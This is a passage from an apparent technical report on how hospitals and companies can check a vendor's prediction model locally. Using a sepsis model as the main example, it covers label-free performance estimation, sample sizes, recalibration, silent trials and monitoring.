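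Ranges based on results from several sites are harder to produce. Four health systems tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model using the same definition of sepsis, so a fifth could see how much its performance varied among them. For a language model, deployers would have to agree on a task and how to score it, then publish their results. Companies with similar help desks could do this, but few know who the others are because developers disclose so little about how their models are used.

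Mukundan and colleagues suggest that institutions make such evidence easier to compare by writing a "Validity Case". This would name the exact claim the institution relies on, the supporting evidence, the people and circumstances covered, and what the institution will do if the evidence fails. For example, a second retailer could check the claim "the model answers refund questions correctly for British customers" against its own situation, but "the model is good at customer service" would be too vague to test.

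Finally, the documented version may not stay in use for long. A hospital usually knows when it installs a new version of a sepsis model, but a company that uses a language model over the internet depends on the developer to announce changes. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Even a change that leaves the average benchmark score the same can alter behaviour elsewhere, as retraining from a new random seed did in the experiments on underspecification. A forecast for a language model should therefore name the exact version and expire when the developer replaces it.

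## How much local testing closes the gap

A deployer can start checking its forecast before recording any outcomes by running the system on its own cases with the output hidden. This takes little effort. Collecting outcomes for a small sample takes more, and testing in live use takes more still. For a hospital, the slowest part is usually waiting for enough patients to develop the outcome.

### Local patients without outcomes

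The easiest useful figure to measure is the share of patients who set off an alert, because this doesn't require knowing which of them had sepsis. The imaginary rural hospital can review 200 of its 1,000 ward stays a month, but it could not tell from the documents whether to expect 160 flagged stays or nearly 350. If it ran the model silently on 500 stays, which would take about two weeks, it would know its alert rate to within about four percentage points, easily enough to tell 16% from 35%.

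The hospital can also compare its patients' characteristics with the developer's, but a difference in inputs doesn't always matter. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of monitoring two chest X-ray models under 30 image changes, such as blur and rotation. An alarm based on the models' internal representation of the images went off for 97% of the changes, and one based on their outputs went off for 52%. When the researchers altered the internal representation in six ways that could not affect the outputs they were studying, the first alarm went off every time and the second never did. Both models had failed the researchers' quality check, so the 97% and 52% may not apply to better models.

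Comparing individual patients is more informative than comparing averages. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on the developer's patients reconstructs unfamiliar patients badly, so the size of the error shows how unusual each patient is. The developer could supply the autoencoder alongside the model and keep its records private. In Dutch data on heart valve patients, some models that looked poor overall did as well on patients who resembled the developer's as they had in their original tests. In other cases, an acceptable overall result hid poor performance in a subgroup. The hospital needed patient outcomes to discover either pattern, since the autoencoder shows only which patients are unfamiliar.

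Some methods estimate performance without outcomes from the deployer's setting. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Suppose a model is right in 80% of the developer's test cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 80% of all the test cases exceed. The deployer then runs the model on its own cases and measures what share exceed the same level. If 72% do, the forecast accuracy is 72%. The only number the deployer needs from the developer is that confidence level, which would fit on a model card.

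On most of the image and text datasets Garg and colleagues tried, the forecast of accuracy was off by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. When the new images showed subtypes absent from the training data, the average error was about 7 to 18 points. A hospital that treats kinds of patients the developer never saw should expect a similarly rough forecast. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare outcome. If 3.5% of patients have sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is 96.5% accurate.

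Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, describe a method that also works for other measures:

1. Train a classifier to tell the source records from the local ones, and give more weight to source cases that look local.
2. Use the weighted source cases, whose outcomes are known, to correct the model's predicted risks.
3. Apply the corrected risks to local cases and add up the expected results. A flagged patient with a corrected risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a correct alert and 0.7 of a false alarm.

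The confidence-level method was tested on 959 combinations of models and US census data. The models predicted facts such as whether a person had a job. For batches of 2,000 people, the method's accuracy forecasts were off by about one standard error on average, or roughly 0.9 percentage points for a model that is 80% accurate. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an error about 1.7 times as large. For AUROC, the method did worse than assuming no change.

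These results have limited relevance to a new deployer. In every test, the source records came from the same US state as the later ones, so the experiment measured change over two years rather than transfer to a different place. Three of the four authors worked for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software. The method requires individual source records with outcomes, so a hospital that has only documents would have to ask the developer to run it.

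### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Both methods depend on an assumption about how the settings differ. Białek and colleagues say in their abstract that their method needs no assumptions about the nature of the shift, but they list among its limitations that it fails if the risk at given inputs changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume this risk stays the same.

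In the table at the start of this report, the developer's model flagged 260 of 1,000 patients, 80 of them correctly. Suppose a deployer runs the model silently on 1,000 of its own patients and gets 320 alerts. At least three things could explain the increase.

| Explanation | Patients with the complication | Correct alerts | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complication is more common, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged | 200 | 160 | 50% | 80% |
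| More patients are of the kind that the model flags, and their risk is unchanged | 117 | 98 | 31% | 84% |
| Staff record inputs differently, which sets off more false alarms | 100 | 80 | 25% | 80% |

Garg and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Even with perfect knowledge of the source data and the target's inputs, nobody can calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy in the target without an assumption that determines how outcomes there depend on inputs. A method that is right under the first explanation must be wrong under the second. In this example, a hospital that knew its own complication rate could at least distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

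Similar limits apply to training a model for a new setting. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this training can fail even when patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both places. They constructed pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, but where reweighting the source cases greatly improves the trained model in one problem and badly damages it in the other.

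Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Under the bound restated in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a learner can need more than √(0.6 × number of possible inputs) cases to get an error below 10% with 90% certainty. If each input consists of 50 yes-or-no answers, that is about 26 million cases. In the same problem, a single target case with a known outcome would be enough.

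These proofs cover worst cases. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that readers have taken such proofs to mean that nearly all problems are hard, when they show only that some are. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings where unlabelled target data provably help. We need experiments to learn how often real settings are favourable, and the evidence is mixed. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* applied models from one hospital to another and found that they generally did worse. Adjusting for differences in the patients' recorded characteristics hardly helped, so the hospitals probably differed in other ways too. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) compared many ways to forecast accuracy without labels, and found that those adapted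 from related problems sometimes did very well and sometimes failed badly.

A deployer might still use the differences they can observe to guess the size of those they can't. *Beyond reweighting* does this when estimating effects in a new population. It measures how far the inputs have shifted, then widens the forecast based on how large the shift in outcomes usually is relative to the shift in inputs. The resulting range reflects the actual uncertainty if the usual ratio also holds for the new pair of populations.

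### A small sample with outcomes

Collecting outcomes avoids the need to guess. Suppose a hospital expects a sepsis model to catch about 60% of cases and wants to measure this to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of sepsis cases it needs is

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92

If 3.5% of encounters involve sepsis, as at Emory, collecting 92 cases takes about 2,600 encounters. A hospital system with 500 encounters a day would reach that total in under a week, while a hospital with 20 a day would need more than four months.

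The next table shows what the smaller hospital would learn as cases accumulate, if the model's true sensitivity is 60%, its AUROC is 0.86 and its predicted risks are right on average. Each range is a 95% interval. The last two columns use formulas by Riley and colleagues, as restated in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025).

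| Sepsis cases | Time at 20 encounters a day | Sensitivity | AUROC | Observed cases ÷ predicted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 month | 39% to 81% | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.65 to 1.54 |
| 92 | 4 months | 50% to 70% | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 200 | 9 months | 53% to 67% | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.87 to 1.15 |

The results from six health systems (the original four, Tufts Medicine and Mass General Brigham) gave a forecast range of 0.72 to 0.95 for version 2's AUROC at a new site. One month of testing at a small hospital would give a narrower range for that hospital than all six results combined, because the data would come from the hospital itself. But the hospital would learn little about sensitivity in a month, and it would need to test for longer to check the predicted risks.

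Researchers who plan validation studies usually ask for more than 92 cases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 and ideally 200 or more. Many published studies have fewer, and the median external validation in the Tufts collection of cardiovascular models had 68. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that simulating the planned study gave more reliable sample sizes than such rules of thumb.

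*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate the sample size for a particular study. The investigator chooses a target precision for each measure, works out how many patients each one needs and uses the largest number, which is usually the one for calibration. To measure the ratio in the table's last column to within about 0.11 either way, the small hospital would need about 310 sepsis cases, or more than 14 months of encounters. A rarer outcome would take longer. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of ovarian cancer surgery, used the method to calculate that a future model would need 1,538 patients for serious complications, which affect 20% of patients, and 18,839 for deaths, which affect 2%. The AUROC part of the calculation used to require trial and error by computer, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample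 size* (2026) gives a direct formula, so a hospital could now do it in a spreadsheet.

Riley's method requires the investigator to assume values for the model's performance, which the study is meant to measure. Sadatsafavi and colleagues use a Bayesian method that replaces each assumed value with a range based on earlier results. In a hypothetical example, they use results from eight other British regions to plan a London test of a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Riley's method gives a sample size of 1,056 patients, and the Bayesian method gives 1,181 because it allows for the assumed values being wrong. Even when documents can't support a forecast by themselves, results from several sites can be used to calculate how large the local test should be.

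Sadatsafavi and colleagues also ask how likely the study is to change the decision for the better. By that standard, London would need considerably fewer patients. This makes sense for a deployer, because a hospital choosing between using the model and ignoring it doesn't need to know the sensitivity to within a few points if both ends of the range lead to the same choice.

A large sample doesn't help if some kinds of patients are more likely to have missing outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) moved a model between American hospitals in a database where an outcome was known only if a doctor had ordered the relevant blood test. It found that correcting for only the differences between patients or only the missing outcomes could misstate the model's performance. Sepsis has the same problem, because patients may not be counted as cases if their doctors never suspected an infection.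 Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, add that the test must use the information available at the time of prediction and patients like those the hospital will use the model on.

A company testing a language model has an easier task, because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. If staff grade 100 answers to real customer questions and 80 are correct, the company knows the accuracy to within about eight points after perhaps a day's work. Rare misbehaviour is much harder to measure. If 1,000 conversations contain none, the true rate could still be 300 per 100,000. To rule out a rate of 10 per 100,000, the company would have to check about 30,000 conversations and find none.

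### Correcting the predicted risks

A local test may show that a model ranks patients well but that its predicted risks are too high or too low. The hospital can then keep the model and recalibrate it:

log odds of corrected risk = a + b × log odds of predicted risk

The intercept, a, raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk. The slope, b, spreads the predictions further apart or brings them closer together. Neither changes the order of the patients as long as b is positive, so the AUROC stays the same.

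Setting the intercept takes much less information than setting the slope. The hospital needs only the hidden scores and a total count of cases, because it chooses the intercept that makes the average corrected risk equal to the share of patients with the outcome. To set the slope, it has to match each patient's score with that patient's outcome.

Sometimes only the slope is wrong. Riley, Archer and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted, so changing the intercept would have achieved almost nothing. But the calibration slope was 0.72, and predicted risks above 20% were too high.

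After recalibration, the Tufts researchers repeated their test for harmful models at the same three alert thresholds (half the average risk, the average risk and twice the average risk).

| Correction | Evaluations with no harm at any threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 132 (17%) |
| Intercept | 53 of 132 (40%) |
| Intercept and slope | 87 of 132 (66%) |

Refitting all of a model's coefficients gave no further improvement on this measure. A hospital whose threshold is close to its average risk may need to correct only the intercept, because that alone removed the harm at the middle threshold for every model. Correcting the slope mattered more at the other two thresholds. Among models of chronic heart failure, correcting the intercept reduced the typical calibration error by only 23%, and also correcting the slope removed nearly all of the rest.

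A third of the evaluations still showed harm after both corrections. One likely reason is that recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. Before any correction, half of the evaluations with an AUROC of at least 0.7 showed no harm, compared with 9% of the rest.

A hospital can also recalibrate too early. With 20 sepsis cases, the observed number could be 54% above the predicted number by chance, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Adjusting the intercept to match would then add an error. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* notes that many clinics can't recalibrate, and advises them to use a typical model only for decisions where the threshold is near the average risk.

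### Silent trials and monitoring

The hospital could have done most of the testing so far with old records. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output. This exposes practical problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a blood result in a completed record may have reached the software an hour after the model needed it. A silent trial also shows how many patients leave or become ill before they have a usable score.

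A test with the alerts hidden can't show what nurses will do with them. The hospital can learn that only by turning the alerts on, ideally in a few wards first and with a comparison group whose alerts stay hidden. Without that group, it could mistake successful treatment for a loss of accuracy.

Monitoring afterwards takes more data than the first test because the hospital has to compare two uncertain figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, it needs about 385 sepsis cases from before the change and 385 from after. A hospital system with 500 encounters a day collects each set of 385 cases in about three weeks. A hospital with 20 encounters a day needs 18 months for each set, by which time the developer may have released a new version.

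The smaller hospital can monitor figures that don't require outcomes, such as the daily alert rate, the average predicted risk and the share of missing inputs. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to examine some records, although it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that automates this process. The method estimates accuracy without labels, and people label cases only when the estimate becomes too uncertain. It is designed for gradual change, such as that in school portraits over several decades, rather than sudden change, such as a hospital replacing its laboratory system overnight.

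### Choosing what to test

Few hospitals can test every product on offer, so they have to use the documents to decide which ones deserve a trial. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down the requirements, and reject any system that would miss one of them even if the developer's best relevant figures held locally.
2. Use the documents and local summary facts to find the requirement that is most in doubt.
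3. Run the system silently and check everything that doesn't depend on outcomes.
4. Collect outcomes for a number of cases fixed in advance, and compare the interval with the requirement.
5. Recalibrate if necessary, check the result on new patients, and only then show the output to staff.

Under this procedure, a deployer can use documents to reject a system but never to approve one, because published figures are more often too high than too low. All five Epic models that outside researchers tested did worse than Epic had reported. A hospital that needs a sensitivity of 80% can therefore reject a model whose developer reports no more than 62% at any workable threshold. It should be more careful about rejecting a model because of a bad result elsewhere, since MetroHealth's PPV was three times what Michigan's results implied.

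The rural hospital's alert rate is the requirement most in doubt, and two weeks of silent running would show whether it is met. The other requirement, a sensitivity of at least 55%, is harder to test because the forecast is so close to that threshold. Even if the true sensitivity were 60%, the hospital would need about 370 sepsis cases, or more than five months of data, before the whole interval was likely to lie above 55%. It might reasonably accept a shorter test that rules out a sensitivity as low as 45%.

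When several products pass the first step, a label-free method may help deployers decide which to test first. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without using any diagnoses from those hospitals. At best, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that only two adjacent models were in the wrong order. Ranking models is easier than forecasting their performance, because an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change their order.

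### Who can do the testing

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly, because performance varies between places and over time. The evidence on sepsis supports testing before use. Even results from six health systems left a wide range of possible performance at the next site, and a month of local data would narrow it.

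The usual reply is that many hospitals can't test locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that belonged to a larger system were more likely to have run these checks. The hospitals least able to test therefore depend most on documentation, and they will have less of it once the federal disclosure rule lapses.

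Money would solve only part of the problem, because a hospital with 20 encounters a day can hire a statistician but will still see only about 250 sepsis cases a year. That is enough to test a model once before adoption and to notice a large drop in performance afterwards, but the frequent retesting that Youssef and colleagues want would mostly detect chance variation.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends asking vendors how they tested a tool, assessing risk and bias, and monitoring quality after adoption, with more effort for tools that could do more harm. A small hospital could follow this guidance by testing its sepsis model thoroughly and its appointment scheduler only lightly.

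Small hospitals could also pool their results. Ten of them would have 92 sepsis cases in two weeks, but only about nine each. The pooled figure would show whether the model works in hospitals of that kind, but a hospital with unusual laboratory habits could still be an exception. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, by Shah, Halamka and colleagues, proposed in 2024 that such a network test health AI. These laboratories would have the staff and independence that a small hospital lacks, but unless they used the hospital's own records, their results would be another external validation on data from elsewhere.

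The developer may be the most practical tester for a hospital without statisticians, because the developer's software already holds the scores and often the outcomes. Epic built a tool for this when version 1 was current. The developer has an interest in a good result, so the hospital should choose the sepsis definition, the exclusions and the threshold before the test starts. It should also ask for the four counts behind the percentages (flagged and unflagged patients, with and without sepsis) and have a clinician check a few dozen records.
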